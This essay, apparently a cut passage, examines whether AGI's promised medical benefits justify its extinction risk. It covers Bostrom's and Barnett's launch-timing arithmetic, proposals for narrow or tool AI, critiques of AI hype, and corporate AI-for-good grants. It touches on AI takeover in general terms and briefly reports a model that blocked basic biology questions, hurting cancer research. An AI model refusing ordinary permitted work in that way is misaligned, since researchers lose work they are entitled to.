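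This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a safe all-purpose AI worker. But it doesn't show that medicine needs such a worker, and advocates of narrow tools deny that it does. It also doesn't show that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Barnett wrote that technology powerful enough to destroy humanity could "just as easily" cure ageing. Another reader objected that curing ageing is one specific goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal that an AI pursued on a large enough scale.

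Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade. His figure is high, since about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 620 million in a decade. But his conclusion holds with the lower figure, because one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive.

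By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. That threshold favors Barnett's side, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death from its first day.

Barnett thinks delay would achieve very little. He considers extinction from AI very unlikely, and argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. A reader called titotal agreed that societies adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is fast, which makes it a strange reason to speed up. Also, people can investigate an air crash and fix the fault, but nobody would be left to do that after extinction.

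The usual reply is that extinction would kill eight billion people and also prevent vast numbers of future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put that number at more than 10^23 in 2003, and argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk therefore outweighs any benefit from faster progress. Barnett answers that AI systems that killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. David Denkenberger objected that this answer works only if their future would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it, and so extend human control only briefly. Denkenberger thought the stakes would still be enormous if there were even a small chance of keeping control permanently.

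### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers the case where future generations don't count. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most of them within decades.

He gives the average living person 40 more years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

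(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

With a 20% risk, the left side is 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, or 28 times the 40 years on the right. The two sides are equal when x is about 97%. More generally, launching is better when x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If success added only 20 years and left quality unchanged, it would be 33%. The result therefore depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom considers conservative but admits he chose somewhat arbitrarily.

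### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching aren't the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. His model treats people with 40 years left to live as having a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18%, which saves 2% of people on average. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2%. The gain and loss almost cancel, and the best wait is eight months. The table gives the best wait for other cases.

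| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip.)

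The death rate in this model is much too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 1 person in 130 dies each year, less than a third of the rate he uses, because most deaths come at the end of long lives. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk reaches about 19%. With the real death rate, that threshold starts at about 6% and rises slowly as today's population ages, and the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade.

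Later versions of the model add assumptions that lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the simple model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for little and the best wait is 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If each extra year of life is also worth less than the last, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 48%.

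Bostrom also assumes that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then usually to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best course would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. But he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban, and he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

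### Objections and replies

Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where many readers attacked it for considering only people now alive. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complex view, and philosophers should work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

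Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait. The reader who found the error in the table also considered what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. The people giving up those years could still expect to live about 1,000 years. An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

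Another reader pointed out that, under the formula, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. He argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is worse because it may leave no one to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis could be highly misleading. But the paper's tables of break-even risks use the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

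In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives would be at risk. He doubts that most would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Jan Kulveit similarly argued on LessWrong that the surgery comparison lets a social planner decide and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This defends the calculation, but unlike a patient considering surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

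Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He takes this as a reason to move faster if society gives priority to the worst off. But the calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment, and several readers doubted that the poor would. If only 1% of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy after success would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 25%.

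The argument also assumes there is no safer way to get the same medicine. Bostrom tested what would happen if death rates fell before anyone launched superintelligence, to the same very low level he assumes it would bring. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grew from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 when he also discounted the future less steeply. He thinks such large gains are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread. His main model, though, has death rates drop on the day superintelligence succeeds, without any such delay.

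One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such gains are over the next 20 to 40 years, although they could change its conclusion considerably. Bostrom gave no estimate in reply, but he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, and said there was perhaps some hope that AI short of full superintelligence could speed up that progress.

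## The case for narrow tools: the same benefits at less risk

Some critics welcome AI in laboratories and hospitals but don't think its scientific benefits are a reason to build AGI. They think specialised programs, or general ones under close human control, can supply the same benefits more safely. Bostrom compared superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, but no surgeon should recommend that operation if a drug would cure the same disease.

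### The principle of the safer alternative

The critics rely on a simple principle: a benefit justifies a risk only if nobody can get the benefit more safely. Alternatives rarely deliver exactly the same benefit, so the principle also needs a version for partial substitutes. Suppose general AI would save b₁ lives and cost r₁ in expectation, while narrow tools would save b₂ and cost r₂. General AI is then the better choice only if

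b₁ − b₂ > r₁ − r₂.

Only the extra benefit of general AI, beyond what narrow tools could provide, should be weighed against its extra risk. Comparing its total benefit with its total risk assumes that narrow tools would save nobody. Counting the lives they would save makes delay easier to justify. By Barnett's reasoning, slowing general AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. If narrow tools prevented half of that year's deaths, the threshold would fall to just under 0.4 points.

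The case for narrow tools also works only if the world can stop at them. If rival companies or countries will build general AI whatever anyone else does, a country that stops at narrow tools still faces much of the risk. Amodei's view that the technology is coming anyway implies that the world cannot choose this safer option.

### Javorsky on borrowed credit

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor, directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes the race to superintelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill in 2011, the medical literature put five-year survival at 20%, and 14 years later she found it was 21.9%. Javorsky (2026) argued in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (also released by the institute as *AI vs Cancer*) that technology companies offer superintelligence as the answer without examining what blocks new treatments.

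Javorsky's main criticism is that this promise draws its credibility from other people's work. She told the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, that it "surfs a little bit" on the progress of smaller models. Scientists build these for one purpose from carefully curated data. One kind predicts whether a new compound will be toxic by learning from compounds whose effects on people are already known. Another helps surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Javorsky said that start-ups and universities, rather than the large AI companies, are developing such tools. The public hears that AI is helping with cancer and concludes that a much more powerful AI would cure it.

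People who say AI could "cure cancer" have very different technologies in mind. According to Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared the story of a man who used ChatGPT while seeking a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer, though the chatbot's role was to help him find the right people and techniques. Amodei, according to Demsas, means AI that builds ever better AI until it can solve everything. That is a loose reading of Amodei, whose essay relies more on large numbers of virtual biologists, but the three technologies are still different, and evidence that tools like AlphaFold can help cure cancer is only weak evidence that the AI Amodei describes would.

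Narrow tools already have some results in patients, without AGI. Demsas cites the MASAI trial, in which AI software for reading mammograms contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments. She also notes that five-year survival is nearly 100% for breast cancer that has not spread and about a third for cancer that has. Earlier detection is a benefit, but a smaller one than that gap suggests, because the five years are counted from diagnosis and finding a tumour sooner starts the count sooner.

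Javorsky wants more money for tools of this kind, a national store of linked cancer data, and reforms to how drugs are tested and paid for. Some of her proposals hardly depend on AI. For instance, she hopes to lower the price of CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers immune cells to attack a cancer, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000, chiefly by using donors' cells instead of each patient's own.

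### Does AI spending displace cancer research?

Javorsky compares a projected $540 billion in private spending on building superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion, which is 1.3% as much. The institute funds most of the country's fundamental cancer research. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she argued that capital is finite, and that too much of it goes to computing and too little to measuring biology and collecting good data.

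The two sums don't compete directly, though, because Congress sets the institute's budget, and a company that cancelled a data centre would not send the savings to cancer researchers. Much of the $540 billion pays for computers that run ordinary commercial products, so counting it all as spending on superintelligence overstates that spending. The $7.2 billion leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer.

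Venture capital is a more plausible way for AI to take money from medicine, since investors can choose between biotech start-ups and AI companies. In her essay, Javorsky wrote that biotech's share of funding was at a 20-year low, and in the Center for Humane Technology interview she said that venture funding of new biotech ideas was at a 10-year low. Biotech's share can fall even if its funding doesn't, because an AI boom enlarges the total. A drop in funding for new biotech ideas would be a real loss, but biotech investment had soared during the pandemic and would probably have fallen anyway. Enthusiasm for AI also brings some money into medicine, including investment in Isomorphic Labs.

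So AI probably displaces some medical investment, but far less than $540 billion. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, went too far when he said that the AI race was robbing cancer research of billions. He suggested redirecting a third of the money. That would be $180 billion, or 25 times the institute's budget, and private investors have no obvious reason to agree.

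The comparison is more useful for judging motives. Anyone who had $540 billion and mainly wanted to cure cancer would not spend nearly all of it on computing.

### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Javorsky's case is about medicine. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is its president, make a similar case about AI in general. All three work for the institute and share a cause, so their agreement is not independent support.

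*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; expanded 2025) proposes that governments "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence while people go on building other kinds of AI. It defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while AlphaGo was extremely capable but could only play Go. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous than those with only one. Aguirre would permit them with great care, but would forbid systems that combine all three.

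Aguirre's "tool AI" is therefore a wider category than narrow AI. It includes a general model that answers difficult questions on any subject but takes no action by itself. He also requires tools to be controllable, which he explains in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. People must make the important decisions. If a system does act alone, its developer must state the probability that it will go wrong and justify that number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Ideally the justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Aguirre wrote that such proofs were possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he called extending them to AI itself very ambitious.

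Tegmark told a Lisbon conference in November 2024 that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). At the same conference a year later, he used the same three properties and named AlphaFold and self-driving cars as tools that have only one or two of them. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports that he wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists are sure it is safe and the public accepts it.

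In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested a way to get knowledge out of powerful neural networks without releasing them. Researchers would train a network to discover an algorithm, then extract it as ordinary code that a computer can check. This might suit problems with a compact solution. AlphaFold 2 would be a harder case, since what it learned is spread over many millions of numerical weights. Researchers would still have to train the powerful network, so the plan makes the product safer but doesn't remove the risks of building the network.

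Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a different design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each is. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals and take no actions. A cancer researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, or which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and would then decide what to do.

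Bengio's Scientist AI would have broad knowledge, so it is a reply to the objection that science needs broad reasoning. Its safety depends on its having no goals, but a user could undermine that by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. The design would therefore need controls on who uses it and how.

The novelist Karl von Wendt, writing for effective altruists, argued that safe, narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit that people expect from AGI. The claim is most plausible for benefits that people can already describe, but Amodei's case depends on discoveries that nobody has thought of yet.

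### A patient who wants AI to slow down

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, hopes that the next generation of AI models will be a disappointment, though she has more to gain from a cure for cancer than most people in this debate. At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she wrote that she had just had her ovaries removed at 35, and that a quarter of women with her mutation develop breast cancer by 40. Amodei was her mentor when he was researching early tests for cancer.

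Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because cancer researchers cannot generate unlimited data or experiment freely, as an AI system can in chess. She also thinks that ever more powerful models have effects far beyond medicine, and that institutions are not ready for those effects. She wrote that she would cheer for such models if curing cancer were the only result of building them.

Pierson's position is less of a sacrifice than the essay's title suggests, because she does not expect a cure to arrive in time. Someone with the same mutation who believed Amodei's forecast might reasonably choose differently. Still, Barnett treats patients as people harmed by delay, and Pierson shows that a patient can weigh the same risks and want the delay.

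She also describes a case in which the dangers of a general model reduced its benefits. Anthropic feared that people might use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A tool that only reads mammograms would not need such a restriction.

### Where narrow tools may fall short

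Defenders of the companies can reply that AlphaFold came from a company pursuing AGI, which supplied the talent and the computers. Javorsky answers that AlphaFold "is a data story" as much as an AI story, because it depended on the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold also needed only modest computing power. The point about talent is stronger, since DeepMind's larger ambition probably helped it recruit the team. But this only shows that a company can produce good tools while trying to build AGI. Hassabis has said that specialised systems could have delivered cures during slower progress towards AGI.

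General models now help scientists to do narrow work, which complicates the critics' argument. Javorsky said that "it's not ChatGPT that is unlocking that progress", but Pierson's doctoral students now use a chatbot to analyse medical data. They used to write the code themselves, and now they describe what they want in plain English. One of them recently made a medical discovery with AI's help.

This is a good argument against allowing only narrow AI, but Aguirre and Bengio can accept it, because they object to general systems that act on their own. But it is hard to keep general systems from becoming autonomous. A chatbot that writes an analysis needs only a little more freedom to run it, choose the next one and order the materials for an experiment. DeepMind intends its Gemini-based systems to eventually automate parts of research, and each step toward that will save scientists time.

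Some medical problems may also need an AI that can reason broadly about living things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, usually a critic of the AI companies, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, but in *F Cancer* he objects that she plays down how important better algorithms are and how far away they are. He thinks beating cancer will take both the economic reforms she wants and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. In the near term, though, he expects the largest gains to come from better tools for people.

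Javorsky doubts that reasoning can do so much, because biology has no simple rules to reason from. She writes that even if computer chips covered the Earth, simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe. This is a weak argument against AI. Trying every possible shape of a protein is also infeasible, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded by avoiding this. Her stronger point is that AlphaFold's shortcut came from a large, clean archive of measurements, and cancer researchers have nothing comparable.

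Unlike Javorsky, Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and he calls this a real drawback, though he claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything". He argues that if waiting proves to be a mistake, people can correct it, but they may not be able to recover from losing control of AI. If tools fall short, he says, people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will share in the benefits. That last claim holds only if the wait is short, because at the present death rate, roughly one in 13 of the people now alive would die in ten years, and more than one in five in thirty.

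Tools have risks too. Javorsky says her approach avoids the "systemic risks" of superintelligence, which may be true of extinction but not of every serious harm. A program that predicts which compounds are toxic, one of her examples, could also help somebody search for poisons. Aguirre is more candid about the risks, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He expects powerful tools to displace huge numbers of workers over a period of years, and worries that they could give malicious people the equivalent of a team of expert chemists. He therefore wants strict limits on which models companies may release for anyone to download and modify, because users can usually remove the safeguards.

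## The case that scientific promises win money, trust and light regulation

Javorsky and Aguirre propose a safer route to the benefits that AI companies promise. Other critics focus on how the companies benefit from making these promises, whether or not they keep them. They argue that promising future cures attracts investment now, makes a company look like a public benefactor and gives governments a reason to regulate it lightly. If these critics are right, the science justification could persuade people even if its premises were false.

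### AGI as the end of the argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because it is so vague, and supposedly so powerful, that every other use of the money seems unimportant by comparison. AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it.

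AI Now also argues that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem, while AGI's promoters need only say that it will change everything. That is a fair criticism of Schmidt's remark and Altman's line about ten gigawatts and cancer, but not of Amodei, who listed the obstacles in biology and explained how he expects AI to get around them. AI Now mentions his essay but doesn't answer that argument.

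In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They point out that companies define AGI to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft sets the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Neither definition mentions science, so a company could meet either one without curing any disease.

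O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, examines the timing of AI forecasts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He argues that forecasts of human-level AI within five to 20 years are near enough to justify huge investment today but too distant for anyone to have to answer for them yet. Researchers have been making similar forecasts since the middle of the twentieth century. He expects private investors to keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, and the public to bear much of the cost of the data centres if they don't.

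O'Sullivan says the companies have cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, and that this role requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". He complains that governments worry too much about future systems, and cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, and the British body that became the AI Security Institute. Both increased official scrutiny of the leading companies, so they don't support his point about minimal regulation very well.

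Some of this criticism also relied on doubts about the technology. AI Now cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved enormously since then, which makes that part of the case much weaker. The argument about promises doesn't depend on it, because a promise can attract money whether or not it is true.

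### Systems that nobody can fully test

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a system built for a specific use because that use determines what counts as failure, but a system meant to do anything has no such standard. This argument applies whatever the developers' motives. Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes its recommendation that researchers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

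AlphaFold 2 is a good example of a well-scoped system because the CASP organisers could check its predictions against experimental results. No equivalent test could cover everything Gemini might do, but a hospital could still test Gemini on one job, such as summarising patients' notes, before using it for that job. The argument is therefore stronger against releasing a general model for every purpose at once than against using one for a purpose that somebody has checked.

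Gebru and Torres's test also rules out more than Aguirre does. He would permit general question-answering models, which would presumably fail the test because their uses are still undefined.

In much of their paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings with technology, and effective altruism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Even if the history is right, it doesn't show whether AGI would be useful or safe, and the argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

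### What promises do before anyone keeps them

The critics can draw on more than thirty years of sociological research on technological promises. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, made the central claim that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a laboratory says its method will one day cure a disease. A funder who believes it provides money and expects progress, and rival laboratories feel they must join in. After a few years the researchers are obliged to deliver something they had only hoped for, and they are judged against the promise that won them money and allies.

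Hydrogen and fuel cells followed this course. *Technological hype and disappointment* found that the excitement started a real race to innovate and a race to make bigger claims. The later disappointment did most damage where nobody had turned the high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments. AI companies have already turned such hopes into data centres, so they might survive disappointment about cures fairly well.

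Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI hype differs from ordinary hype because its promises extend into an undefined future where nobody can check them. Promoters of a vague technology can change the promise, whereas a product with one narrow use, such as insulin, either works or visibly fails. The theory is based on company leaders' statements and includes no measurements. Amodei's forecast that cancer will be a relic in less than a decade fits it less well, because the forecast has a date and people will be able to check it.

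The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond the hype* (De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews between February and August 2020 with 30 people working on AI and robots for health care, 18 of them scientists. One scientist who studied robots for social care called the hype "a marketing gimmick, a lot of the time", but admitted that it was the reason they had substantial funding. Early-career researchers felt they had to promise large benefits to win grants, and feared funding would collapse if the technology fell short. Senior scientists, who already had grants or permanent jobs, were more openly sceptical.

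Hype also affected which work got attention. Most interviewees thought tools such as diagnostic software and digital pathology had the most potential, but that businesses and governments found robots more exciting. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The interviews show promises winning research grants, which are tiny compared with the sums AI companies raise.

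### The Strategic Computing Initiative

AI has already been through one such cycle with public money. In the 1980s the Reagan administration launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to make general advances in AI. According to AI Now, the reasons were new military capabilities, fear that Japan would dominate the field, and business opportunities. The programme spent about a billion dollars and, AI Now says, failed to meet its own goals. AI Now also sees a similarity to today's methods, since the planners relied on more computing power and data rather than on new scientific ideas.

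The parallel is useful but inexact. The initiative promised weapons rather than cures, and it depended on government money. Today's companies have customers, and would still have products to sell if the promised cures never came. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than eleven times the cost of the whole programme, without adjusting for inflation.

The same period shows that a successful promise can also do harm by drawing resources away from other research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, recall that the AI industry once focused entirely on expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists, while researchers neglected deep learning for decades. Deep learning is the method behind both AlphaFold and today's language models. O'Sullivan fears that the race to AGI is now taking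 resources from other approaches in the same way.

### From a celebrated result to a patient's interests

None of these critics traces the whole route from a protein program to lighter regulation, but their claims fit together into one:

1. Scientists and journalists celebrate a result.
2. The label "AI" connects it with very different products.
3. Companies promise a cure in the future.
4. Objections to AI then look like costs to patients.

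Scientific results from AI are celebrated, and the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold is the obvious example. A result can be celebrated before other scientists have checked it properly. AI Now mentions a paper in Nature that reported more than 40 new materials from a laboratory run by AI. Two materials chemists soon objected that the paper contained systematic errors.

Some evidence suggests that the label works as the critics say. One of De Togni and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to "a salad bowl of different technologies", and another suspected that the field's terms were partly marketing. A surgeon described a patient's son who assumed that a robotic operation must be better than the standard one, although the surgeon controlled the robot throughout and wasn't sure it reduced complications. So an impressive label can raise people's confidence in a treatment. But the interviews can't show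 whether admiring AlphaFold makes people think better of ChatGPT, as Javorsky's complaint about borrowed credit assumes.

The promises are documented, some in appeals for money such as Anthropic's video for investors. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that superintelligence would solve problems nobody had thought people could solve. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI motivate Stargate. They may be right, but fast-growing sales also gave investors a reason to invest, and nobody has separated the two motives. The claim that promises of cures, in particular, brought in much of the money is therefore an inference.

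The claim that scientific promises win trust is even more doubtful. If Amodei is right that most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, that promise may be reducing trust in the companies.

Some arguments do treat objections as harmful. Barnett counts the deaths from delay, and Altman presents a choice between curing cancer and teaching children. O'Sullivan describes a similar reversal in the race between companies, where "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness", though the reason he gives for hurrying is fear of less careful rivals rather than the needs of sick people.

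The link from these arguments to actual laws is the weakest part of the case. Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025, but they offer no evidence of the legislators' motives. Rivalry with China, or companies' dislike of 50 sets of rules, could explain the vote on its own. Congress did not pass the ban, and according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump tried to impose it by executive order that December.

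### What defenders can reply

People can believe a promise and also profit from it. The people De Togni and colleagues interviewed thought their work was worthwhile and warned against the hype, while also using it to win grants. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. O'Sullivan writes that this crisis "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The events don't prove that, because employees who believed in the mission could also have thought Altman was the best person to carry it out.

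A reader could accept everything the critics say about money and influence and still expect AGI to cure cancer, because a motive for making a claim doesn't refute it. *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app*, which applies research on expectations to a health technology, explains that this research takes no position on whether the technology works or the promise is worthy. But the critics' account does weaken one common reason for believing a promise, the size of the investment behind it, which is poor evidence if a promise can attract investment whether or not it is true.

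Large promises sometimes come true. The people who kept believing in deep learning while it was neglected turned out to be right, and Hassabis's belief that learning systems could solve scientific problems led to AlphaFold. Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs. Critics who cite only failed programmes as precedents are not using a fair sample, and neither is Amodei in his list of great discoveries.

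AI executives warn of dangers as well as promising benefits. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development because of the danger to humanity, and AI stocks fell over the same days. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, such warnings conveniently draw attention away from existing harms. AI Now thinks such warnings help to sell AI by making it seem all-powerful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, also think doomsday scenarios resemble hype, since both attract attention and suggest that time is running out.

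Warnings probably make the technology sound impressive, but if promises and warnings both count as marketing, almost nothing a company says could count against the theory. Warnings have also led to proposals for stricter rules. Bareis and colleagues describe a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. Its supporters justified it by the risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but a company that wanted only light regulation would have had good reason not to encourage the fears behind it.

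## Corporate AI-for-good programmes: public benefit or reputation?

AI companies also give money and computing to scientists and charities, and outsiders can check these gifts more easily than promises about the future. The companies use the term "AI for social good" for programmes that apply AI to health, climate, disasters or development, usually at no charge. If Amodei is right that only delivered benefits will win trust, these programmes matter a good deal. But a company may have several reasons for running one, including to find customers.

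### What the companies give

Google launched AI for Social Good in October 2018 with a $25 million competition, the AI Impact Challenge, and 20 organisations shared the money the following year. Its charitable arm, Google.org, has since turned towards science. Less than six weeks after the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google.org's head, Maggie Johnson (2024), called the prize "proof that AI can deliver incredible breakthroughs for scientists" in *Google.org’s $20 million fund for AI and science*. Fourteen months later, *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported who had received the money.

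In February 2026 Google opened a $30 million competition for "Nobel-level breakthroughs" (Google, 2026). The sum had grown to $36 million by October, when *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) named the winners. More than 3,000 applicants entered, according to *UCT gets R26m Google grant for AI drug research* (ITWeb, 2026). The University of Cape Town won $1.6 million to study how genetic differences affect the way African patients process medicines. Winners also get cloud credits and six months of free technical help. Most of the projects in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI* (Google.org) are specialised tools or datasets, such as a map of DNA damage or a tool that forecasts battery wear, so Google is using AlphaFold's Nobel Prize to promote similar specialised work.

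Microsoft started AI for Earth in July 2017 with $2 million. By the following January it had raised this to $50 million over five years, for work on climate, agriculture, biodiversity and water, according to Microsoft's *How AI for Earth can be a force multiplier for sustainability solutions* (2018). In 2020 Microsoft added AI for Health, a five-year, $40 million programme, to what it called a $165 million AI for Good initiative. Its AI for Good Lab now has six branches, which pair Microsoft's data scientists with local researchers. Microsoft lists projects that detect wildfires using cameras in California, assess damage after disasters and predict malnutrition in Kenya, but doesn't give the Lab's budget or any evaluation results alongside them.

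The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to spend. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for reducing AI's risks. In December 2025 it hadn't said how quickly it would pay this out, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The following March, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, set a target of spending at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year. That would be a huge increase if the nonprofit gave only $7.6 million in 2024, as Griffin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*.

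The foundation has since announced three large health commitments:

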